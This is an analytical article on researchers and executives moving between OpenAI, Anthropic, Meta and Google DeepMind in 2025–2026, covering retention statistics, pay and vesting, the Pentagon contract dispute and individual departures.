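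SignalFire has not updated the 8 to 1 figure. Its next yearly report, SignalFire (2026), covers the growth of the labs' finance, legal and sales departments but gives no new retention rates and no new ratio between OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer figures come from a different firm, Zeki. The 8 to 1 ratio was already a year old when Karpathy moved in May 2026, and SignalFire had published it before Meta began its hiring drive.

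### SignalFire's explanations and its interests

To explain Anthropic's position, SignalFire wrote that the company gave its employees autonomy, welcomed unconventional thinkers and open debate, allowed flexible work, and let people advance without becoming managers. SignalFire also suggested that engineers like to work for companies whose products they use, and that Claude was becoming a favourite among developers.

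These explanations are plausible, but job histories can't confirm them because they record only where people went and when. They would look the same whether engineers had moved for safety, money or the prospect of valuable shares. SignalFire attributed some of its points to Anthropic employees but didn't describe a survey or interviews. It was more careful about Claude, citing "several informal measures" and saying only that the product "may be" helping with recruitment.

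In its August report, SignalFire tested one popular explanation, that engineers stay longer at companies that publish a lot of open-source software. Across more than 20 companies, it found a weak correlation in the opposite direction (−0.27). It published no similar test of autonomy or culture at the labs.

By late July, SignalFire was giving a different main reason why employees stay at Anthropic. *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) says that most stay because they believe in the company's mission, which was not among the reasons SignalFire listed in May. SignalFire produced the article with Nick Lewis, who ran recruitment for Anthropic's commercial staff. He presumably knew a great deal about how Anthropic hires, but attracting applicants was also his job. The article reports that 88% of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic accept, but does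 not say how many of them came from OpenAI.

SignalFire has a financial interest in reports of this kind. Its website promotes Beacon and its recruiting help to founders of start-ups it hopes to invest in, and a striking finding about hiring advertises those services. This gives the firm more reason to publish dramatic numbers than to favour Anthropic. It describes itself as an early-stage investor and lists neither Anthropic nor OpenAI among its notable investments. Still, because of its cooperation with Anthropic's recruiters, its explanations deserve more caution than its counts.

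### Meta's recruitment in the summer of 2025

Within weeks of SignalFire's first report, OpenAI was losing well-known researchers to Meta. Reuters (2025) reported that Meta was staffing a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, after senior staff left and its Llama 4 model was poorly received.

In late June, SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly recruits four former OpenAI researchers to its superintelligence lab* (2025) named Trapit Bansal, who had reportedly been key to starting OpenAI's reinforcement learning work, and Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had helped set up its Zurich office. Two days later, Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported four more: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, also joined Meta, bringing the number of named recruits to ten. Palazzolo and Huang, in *What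 Zuckerberg's New AI Team is Good At*, counted 14 researchers hired by Meta in a few weeks and said most of the recruits came from OpenAI.

No comparable group of named researchers is known to have gone from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2025. Keenable's *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* lists 51 direct moves between frontier labs from January 2025 to late August 2026. The most common route was OpenAI to Meta, with 13 moves, so fewer than 13 of the listed moves were from OpenAI to Anthropic. An AI system compiled the list from public reports, so it may contain errors and it omits unreported moves, but it is consistent with the individual news stories.

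The list is consistent with SignalFire's ratio, which covers engineers in general, most of whom would not be covered in the press. But it complicates the idea that Anthropic was OpenAI's main problem. In the summer of 2025, another rival took the most prominent people from OpenAI, and it was offering them enormous sums.

The size of Meta's offers is disputed. Altman said in June that Meta had offered his employees bonuses of $100 million. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes packages worth up to $300 million over four years, but Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called reports of such sums false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Labs usually give researchers much of their pay in shares that vest in stages over several years, and anyone who leaves forfeits the unvested shares. Meta offered cash and compensation for the forfeited shares, so its recruits could leave without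 the usual financial loss.

Altman said that summer that "none of our best people" had accepted Meta's offers. The claim became hard to defend in late July, when Wagner (2025), in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*, reported that Meta had made Zhao, who had worked on the original ChatGPT, the new group's chief scientist.

Anthropic lost people to Meta too. Jackson names two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin. Dario Amodei said that Meta had hired far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, and "not for lack of trying". The named cases fit his claim, with ten from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Relative to staff size, though, the difference could be slight. In the invented companies of 2,000 and 500 engineers, ten departures would be 0.5% of the larger staff and two would be 0.4% of the smaller. A fair comparison would need the real headcounts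 and the number of people Meta approached at each lab.

### Anthropic refuses to match offers

Amodei explained his response in a Big Technology Podcast episode released on 30 July 2025, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. Anthropic assigns each new employee a level that determines their pay, and it does not negotiate the level. He had told all staff on Slack that Anthropic would not abandon this system to respond to individual offers. Amodei said that a person should not earn ten times more than an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, threw a dart at a board and hit that person's name.

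His main argument was therefore about fairness between colleagues. He also thought panicking and treating people unequally would damage the company more than losing a few employees. He called the episode "a unifying moment" and said Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which was not for sale.

It is credible that some employees turned Meta down, since Amodei said he had spoken to plenty of them. Their reasons are less certain. Burleigh gave Anthropic's valuation as $61.5 billion, while Shibu (2025), in *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*, reported that it was close to raising money at $170 billion. Employees with shares had good reason to expect them to become much more valuable, so staying may have been a sound financial decision as well as a sign of commitment. Anthropic, which had far less money than Meta, also saved a great deal by refusing to match offers.

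### OpenAI pays more and vests sooner

OpenAI took the opposite course, and started before Meta made its offers. Nolan reported in early June that some of OpenAI's top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year. To keep people from joining Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI had reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more.

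In August, the day before OpenAI was due to launch GPT-5, Altman announced a "special one-time award" for researchers and engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety, citing "movement in the market". About 1,000 people, roughly a third of the full-time staff, were to receive it, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout*. Top researchers could expect several million dollars each, and engineers an average of hundreds of thousands. TechBriefly (2025) adds that OpenAI would pay the award quarterly for two years, in cash, shares or both. This schedule gave people a reason to stay if leaving meant losing the remaining payments.

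The award resembled Anthropic's policy in that OpenAI set the amounts by role and seniority rather than simply matching Meta's offer to each person. OpenAI's earlier counteroffers, however, were the kind of individual deal that Amodei rejected.

Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reported that OpenAI's stock-based compensation in 2025 averaged $1.5 million for each of about 4,000 employees, roughly six times what Google had paid before its stock market listing, after adjusting for inflation. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, reported that OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion in total that year, which matches this average. The leading researchers probably received far more than most of their colleagues.

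OpenAI also let new employees own their shares sooner. Technology companies usually make recruits wait 12 months before any shares vest, a rule known as a cliff. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, explains that a quarter of the grant usually vests at that point. Anyone who leaves or loses the job earlier gets nothing. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was eliminating the cliff. Musk's xAI had made a similar change over the summer.

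Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reported that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks. Under the old rule, they might have worried about being dismissed before receiving any shares. Nusca attributed the change to competition for staff, and both explanations could be true. The new terms probably helped OpenAI recruit, but also removed one reason for new employees to stay through the first months.

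## January to April 2026: new arrivals from OpenAI and the Pentagon dispute

Some people left OpenAI despite better pay and faster vesting. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress, had joined Anthropic by mid-January 2026, when her move became public. OpenAI had scrapped its vesting cliff a month earlier. Vallone was one of several people who went from OpenAI to Anthropic that year, including Max Schwarzer and Jacob Coxon.

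Vallone had spent three years at OpenAI. She founded its Model Policy research team and contributed to GPT-4, GPT-5 and its reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In her last year there, she studied how a model should respond when a user seems emotionally dependent on it or shows early signs of mental illness. Field (2026) reported in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* on 15 January that she called this a question "with almost no established precedents". By then some users, including teenagers, had taken their own lives after conversations with chatbots, several families had filed lawsuits, and the US Senate had held hearings.

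At Anthropic she joined the alignment team and reports to Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that safety came second to products. The evidence that she had a similar complaint is second-hand. Two people familiar with her exit told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission, to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. She did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. "Impossible" could mean that OpenAI gave her too little support, or that nobody knows how to do this well, in which case she would face the same problem at Anthropic.

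### OpenAI puts ChatGPT first

The Financial Times report, republished by The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), attributed the exits of Vallone, Jerry Tworek and Tom Cunningham to OpenAI's shift of resources from exploratory research to ChatGPT.

Ten current and former employees described the shift. OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that in the months before the report, executives had often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or had granted too little to test their ideas. The teams behind Sora and DALL-E, which generate video and images, felt neglected. A former senior employee said that people outside the main projects always felt like "a second-class citizen". OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. In December Altman had declared a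 "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks and Claude got better at writing code.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's computing power and investment, with hundreds of projects that went beyond any single product.

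Chen and the employees could both be right. Research on language models can be long-term too, and Chen named an automated researcher as the goal of OpenAI's long-term plan. The employees mostly complained about how little was left for other approaches. Leike's Superalignment team had also complained in 2024 that managers refused it computing power, but most of the neglected work this time was unrelated to safety. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, thought falling behind on models would not seriously hurt the company, because its advantage now came from the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT.

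Tworek's exit fits the newspaper's explanation well. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* describes him as a key figure in GPT-4, ChatGPT and OpenAI's first coding models. He most recently ran the team for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In January he told colleagues that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

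He meant continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it learned before. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders had turned down his requests for more staff and computing power, and that this ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. The Decoder took Tworek's farewell as a dig at Altman's focus on products and revenue. But people familiar with the dispute told the Financial Times that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model design more promising.

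Anthropic would have been an odd choice for someone with Tworek's doubts, since it also builds large language models. He instead founded his own lab, Core Automation, which is looking for learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, The Decoder reported. By August it was seeking up to $500 million, and according to Axios (2026) it had drawn significant talent from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

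Cunningham, an economist, fits the explanation less well. He left in September 2025, three months before the code red, and his complaint was about independence. In an internal farewell message, he wrote that the economic research team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a report by Wired. Wired's anonymous sources said that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses.

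OpenAI denied suppressing research, and a spokesman said it had expanded the team's work since hiring its first chief economist. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in writing that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution" and had to take responsibility for the outcomes of the technology it was releasing. This suggests that the company's position affects how it handles research, so Cunningham could reasonably have read it as confirming his complaint. Cunningham now works on measuring AI capabilities at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*.

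So only Vallone went to Anthropic, and the Financial Times' explanation doesn't fit her case well. Her research was about the people who use ChatGPT, so prioritizing ChatGPT should not have deprived it of resources the way it did Tworek's.

### The terms Anthropic refused

In late February, a public dispute over the military use of AI gave the press a new explanation for people's moves. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. Government analysts and planners used Claude for intelligence work, simulations and cyber operations.

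Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its models for mass surveillance inside the United States and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop both limits and let the military use its models "for any lawful purpose".

Amodei refused on 26 February and gave a different argument for each limit. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model could automatically combine them into a full picture of every American's life. A promise to stay within the law would not prevent this, because buying the data is legal.

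He objected to autonomous weapons mostly on technical grounds. He thought they might one day prove critical for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but it had not accepted.

The Pentagon said that it would follow the law and that a private company should not dictate how it handled national security. Amodei agreed that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and that it was free to choose another supplier. But the Pentagon had also threatened to take action if Anthropic kept the limits. It might declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before applied to an American firm, or use the Defense Production Act to force the limits' removal. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied Claude was essential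 to it.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider. He also told the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

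### The contract OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. It published the main clauses on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and amended them on 2 March.

| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's contract, 27 February | OpenAI's contract after 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | No announced change |
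| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even where the law allows it | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as defined by existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous, for now | None where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No announced change |

OpenAI said that it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against using AI for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It argued that its contract protected these red lines better than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's, because it had safeguards beyond the wording. The models would run only in the cloud. OpenAI would keep control of its safety systems, including the software that checks for forbidden uses, and its security-cleared staff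 would be involved. If the government broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

These are real safeguards, and the cloud rule matters most for weapons. OpenAI reasoned that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model running on the device, which the contract does not allow. This argument is weaker for a weapon that stays connected to a data centre, because OpenAI would then have to rely on its own monitoring and staff.

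The original contract was much less convincing on surveillance. Amodei had complained that existing law was already too loose. OpenAI pointed out that the contract referred to the laws as they stood, so a later, looser law would not weaken its limits, but this did not address his complaint. The contract protected only "private information", which, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explained, would have left out location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers. Amodei had described such purchases two days before OpenAI published the contract.

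After a widespread backlash, Altman renegotiated the contract with the Pentagon. The new language bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans and explicitly covers commercially acquired data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement. Altman told employees that the company should not have rushed the announcement, which "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

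The amendment closed the gap that Amodei had described, though words such as "deliberate" and "intentionally" leave some doubt about whether it covers data on Americans that the military collects incidentally. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled messages that week had only raised more questions. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded in a comment quoted by TechRadar that the first version had "left legitimate questions unanswered". He thought the new wording answered them, but added that nobody should have to take AI labs or intelligence agencies on trust.

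OpenAI also told the government that its rival Anthropic should not be labelled a supply-chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. This was generous, but it also suited OpenAI, which did not want a precedent that the government could use against any lab and was facing accusations of taking advantage of Anthropic's trouble. A Pentagon official told Axios that Anthropic had failed to reach a deal because of "personal vendettas".

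The Pentagon made its formal determination on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. Later that month Rita Lin, a judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation, but in April Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington had declined to pause it. In August Lin ruled one of the two designations unlawful, writing that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

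The Washington court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think the second law required hostile intent, and that it was enough that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about Claude refusing a task during an operation. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

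### Schwarzer and the Pentagon explanation

Max Schwarzer, a vice-president of research at OpenAI who headed post-training, announced his move to Anthropic during the Pentagon dispute. He had led post-training for the reasoning models o1 and o3, and his team had delivered GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3-Codex, according to The Times of India's *OpenAI VP leaves hours after Sam Altman's Pentagon deal, joins Anthropic*.

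The Times of India's headline linked Schwarzer's departure to the Pentagon only by timing. Another article, *VP of Research Max Schwarzer Departs for Anthropic Amidst Pentagon Contract Controversy* (2026), went further, dating his post to 3 March, "mere hours" after OpenAI formalised the contract, and citing unnamed analysts who saw a "values-driven migration" to Anthropic.

The timing is weaker evidence than these articles suggest. OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, four days before Schwarzer's post on 3 March, and the amendment that came shortly before the post made the contract stricter. Four days is very little time for the head of a large team to decide to leave, agree on a job with a rival and tell his colleagues. It is possible, particularly for someone with friends at Anthropic, and a vice-president might have known of the negotiations before the public did. It is more likely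 that he had been considering the move for some time and that the contract at most influenced when he announced it.

Schwarzer's post, quoted at length in exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026), supports this. He wrote that he had been "thinking about going back to technical research for quite some time" and wanted to "get back into the weeds" of reinforcement learning. He said that many of the people he most trusted and respected had joined Anthropic over the previous couple of years, and that he was impressed by the company's "talent, research taste and values". He was also proud of his work at OpenAI and confident that his team would do well without him. The quoted text does not mention the Pentagon.

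His word "values" could still allude to the dispute, since it appeared while Anthropic was publicly refusing the government on moral grounds. His hope of supporting his friends at Anthropic "at this important time" could too. The company was under threat of losing every customer that worked for the Pentagon, and this may well be what he meant. But sympathy with Anthropic that week doesn't mean he left OpenAI because of its contract, and he said nothing against the contract.

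His wish for hands-on work is easy to believe, because he gave up a vice-presidency to become a member of technical staff, the ordinary title for a researcher at Anthropic. That wish explains why he stopped managing, but he could presumably have asked OpenAI for a research job. The chance to work with former colleagues better explains why he chose Anthropic. Durk Kingma also looked forward to rejoining old colleagues when he moved there in 2024. If researchers follow people they trust, each move makes the next one more likely, and the flow can continue after the original grievance has faded.

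### Kalinowski's resignation

Caitlin Kalinowski announced on Saturday 7 March that she had resigned from OpenAI over the contract. She had joined in November 2024 from Meta, where she worked on augmented-reality glasses and Oculus headsets, and had previously worked at Apple. She wrote that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal* (Oreskovic, 2026) also quotes her as saying that the decision was "about principle, not people" and that she deeply respected Altman.

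She later narrowed her objection in a message quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI’s head of robotics resigns over Pentagon deal*. She wrote that the announcement was "rushed without the guardrails defined" and that hers was "a governance concern first and foremost". Altman had already admitted something close to this to employees, but she drew a more serious conclusion from it, and the amendment, by then five days old, did not satisfy her.

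An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the agreement made the company's red lines clear: "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". That statement, quoted in Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), is more absolute than the published contract, which bars the AI from independently directing weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also corrected press reports about the rank of the robotics leader who resigned. She was responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division, and was neither its head nor a researcher, according to a statement in The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). The correction doesn't change why she left, but it is a reason to leave her out of any count of researchers.

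Kalinowski, who objected to the contract, did not announce a move to Anthropic, which had refused similar terms. She said she was taking a little time and would stay focused on "responsible physical AI". Schwarzer did move to Anthropic, but he did not mention the contract. His silence is a little more informative because OpenAI had dropped its lifelong ban on criticism in 2024, and Kalinowski's post showed that a senior employee could attack the deal in public and still write warmly of former colleagues. He may have preferred to avoid a quarrel, but it would be wrong to assume he shared her reasons.

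### Scandinaro goes the other way

A month before Schwarzer's move, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, a safety specialist, from Anthropic. Altman announced on 3 February that Scandinaro would be head of preparedness. Tang reports in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* that OpenAI had advertised the job in December with base pay of up to $555,000 a year.

In a post quoted by The Decoder, Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" alongside the technology's benefits, and added, "There's a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it!" OpenAI had just given a new coding model a "high" risk rating for cybersecurity, so he had urgent work to do there. Someone who thinks the danger is near may want to join OpenAI for safety reasons, to change how a leading lab handles it. The pay and the promotion may also have influenced his decision.

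The importance of his new job counts against Benzinga's claim that no comparable Anthropic researcher had gone to OpenAI, but his old job gives the claim some support. Tang describes him only as a staffer who had been "listed as being on an AI safety team", which does not suggest that he led it. Going by the jobs they left, he was less senior than Vallone, who had founded a research team, and Schwarzer, who was a vice-president.

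Benzinga can't rely on that measure, however, because its own list includes Karpathy, who was not working at OpenAI in 2026. Its claim holds only as a claim about fame. Scandinaro's move does refute the broader idea that people who care about safety move only from OpenAI to Anthropic. Less than three weeks after the news that Vallone had moved to Anthropic's alignment team, Scandinaro, who worked on safety at Anthropic, had agreed to lead preparedness at OpenAI.

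## June to August 2026: recruitment before the stock market listings

On 6 June 2026, less than three weeks after Karpathy's announcement, Clive Chan said that he had left OpenAI for Anthropic. Unlike Karpathy, he moved directly from one company to the other. He was an engineer at OpenAI and the second person hired for its programme to design its own AI chips. Pulse 2.0's *Clive Chan joins Anthropic after helping build custom AI chip program* (2026) reports that he had spent about 2.4 years at OpenAI and had already started his new job.

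"I don't think there's a better chip design team anywhere," Chan wrote of the team he was leaving, in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic poaches OpenAI's second-ever chip engineer as both companies race toward IPOs*. In the same post, which now財經's *AI丨OpenAI晶片2號員工過檔Anthropic 被價值觀和抱負打動* summarises in Chinese, he said that he still wanted to climb a new peak from the bottom and that Anthropic's talent, values and ambition had impressed him.

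The first of these reasons is plausible, because Anthropic would have given an engineer the chance to start again from scratch. OpenAI and its partner Broadcom planned to start installing their custom chips in the second half of 2026, so Chan's project was close to its first results. Anthropic was reportedly still considering whether to build chips at all. In August it hired Amir Salek, who had run Google's AI chip business until 2022, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* reports that the company had begun advertising jobs for the effort.

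"Values" is harder to interpret. Max Schwarzer had used the same word in March, also next to "talent", and neither man said which values he meant. The word may refer to safety, or it may be ordinary praise for a new employer.

### Jumper and Shazeer leave Google DeepMind

Later in June Google DeepMind lost two of its best-known researchers. Noam Shazeer announced that he was going to OpenAI, and two days later John Jumper said he was joining Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design that ChatGPT and its rivals use. Google had paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his team from the start-up Character.ai. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins.

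Axios reported no reason from either Jumper or Shazeer. It listed what top researchers generally consider: money, access to computing power, a company's chances of leading the field, and whether they trust its leaders to use that power responsibly. Any of these could apply to either of them, so the list does little to explain their decisions.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) provides more evidence, although it too is indirect. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash-heavy offers from rivals, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the attraction of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they listed. Some researchers also felt that work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, was displacing the open-ended science they had joined to do. OpenAI's researchers had made a similar complaint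 about ChatGPT in January.

This last explanation could fit Jumper. The Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors over the previous year, many of them to work related to Gemini. Thirteen of the paper's 29 authors have now left, and two AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed Jumper to Anthropic. But the explanation fits Shazeer badly, because he was one of Gemini's leaders.

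It also does not show why Jumper chose Anthropic and Shazeer chose OpenAI. If Jumper's choice is a sign of confidence in Anthropic, Shazeer's should count equally for OpenAI. Benzinga's tally would leave out both men because it compared only moves between the two companies.

Anthropic attracted more of DeepMind's leavers than OpenAI did. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, found that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Nearly two people therefore joined Anthropic for each one who joined OpenAI, well below the 8 to 1 ratio that SignalFire reported in 2025. However, SignalFire's ratio covers moves between OpenAI and Anthropic, while Zeki's figures cover people leaving a third company. Anthropic also hired senior people from elsewhere, including Eric Boyd, who had spent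 17 years at Microsoft and ran its AI platform, as head of infrastructure (Haranas, *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*, 2026).

### OpenAI rehires its former staff

OpenAI had been recruiting since the start of the year, and some of its hires were former employees. On 14 January Fidji Simo, then its head of applications, announced that Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz were returning from Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's start-up. Zoph and Metz had co-founded the start-up, and Schoenholz was on its founding team. At least one other Thinking Machines researcher, Lia Guy, was reportedly moving to OpenAI.

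The circumstances of Zoph's exit are disputed. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites a report that Murati told her staff she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, that Murati fired him on the Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him. She also said the hiring had been in progress for several weeks. Zoph did not comment on the record.

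A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines employees told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The researcher also suggested that Simo saw a chance to damage a competitor's fundraising, because investors dislike founders leaving. Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion but had released only one product, and the researcher said its unclear product plans had frustrated some staff. These claims come from one anonymous person outside both companies, though they are at least consistent with the jobs the three took, which were in Simo's product organisation and not in research.

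Zoph stayed about five months. In June he left OpenAI for the second time, and Axios described this exit as unexplained.

Lilian Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, left it that summer. She said that her health had suffered under the demands of co-founding a company, and that she would prefer a role with a narrower focus. Days later The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. She would reportedly work on recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could do a growing share of the work of building better ones. Weng had been OpenAI's head of safety systems until 2024. Her case, like that of Schulman, who left Anthropic after six months, shows why a list of departures from a lab can overstate its permanent losses.

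### The safety executives who left in July

On 9 July, Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July. In the opening, Chang did not name the executive but noted that several former OpenAI employees had already gone to Anthropic, so a reader could easily have guessed that this one was going there too.

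The executive was Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist. 莊's *OpenAI再失一名元老！首席未來學家月底離職、服務逾9年、敢跟馬斯克拍桌* gives the same leaving date and reports that Achiam announced his exit on 8 July. He had joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017. He led its mission alignment team from September 2024 until OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, then became chief futurist, assessing AI's future risks and benefits. He also worked on government regulation with OpenAI's head of global affairs.

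Achiam did not name a new employer. He said that nothing in particular had prompted the decision and that he had been considering it for a long time. He also said that he could work towards safe AGI from outside a frontier lab, which almost rules out Anthropic as his next employer. He may have resented the loss of his team, though he did not say so.

Achiam decided against working at a frontier lab, although Anthropic would presumably have welcomed him. He had a record of speaking up for safety and was on friendly terms with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Achiam testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Musk had once called him a jackass during an argument about AI safety. Colleagues including Amodei thanked him with a golden statue of a jackass, inscribed with a message to keep being one for safety.

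The description "safety chief" in Chang's headline better suits Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, who told colleagues in the same week that he was leaving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) connects his exit with a reorganisation that put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice-president in charge of alignment research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He said the reorganisation would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models and products. It also left them reporting to a research executive, which could help them influence how OpenAI builds a model but make it harder for them to oppose releasing one.

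Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, and in August the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left. None of these four people was reported to be going to Anthropic.

Several business executives left at around the same time, including Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributed the changes mainly to strategy, as Greg Brockman rebuilt the leadership before a stock market listing in the hope of overtaking Anthropic in sales to businesses. One unnamed source called the exits an overdue removal of underperforming leaders, but that does not seem to explain every exit. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) reports that Simo moved to a part-time advisory role because of illness, and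 Achiam described his exit as his own decision.

So OpenAI had a great many departures that summer, but of the people named here only Chan is known to have gone to Anthropic.

### How an expected listing changes a job offer

Both companies were still private and preparing to sell shares to the public. Haranas wrote in July that Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion and was expected to list that year. OpenAI was worth $852 billion. According to 莊, Altman had said OpenAI could list as early as 2027, and estimates of its value at that point exceeded $1 trillion.

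Labs pay researchers partly in shares, so these prospects affected what a job offer was worth. In a hypothetical example, a lab offers a recruit shares worth $4 million at its latest valuation, vesting over four years. The lab fixes the number of shares at the start, so the grant would be worth $8 million if the share price doubled and $2 million if it halved.

Google or Meta can offer shares worth the same $4 million with less risk, because the recruit can sell them on the stock market as soon as they vest. Kahn and Goldman report that both companies had sped up vesting for AI researchers, so that some could sell shares within months. Owners of private shares usually can't sell without the company's consent, and may have to wait years for a listing. Even then, a lock-up normally stops employees from selling straight away.

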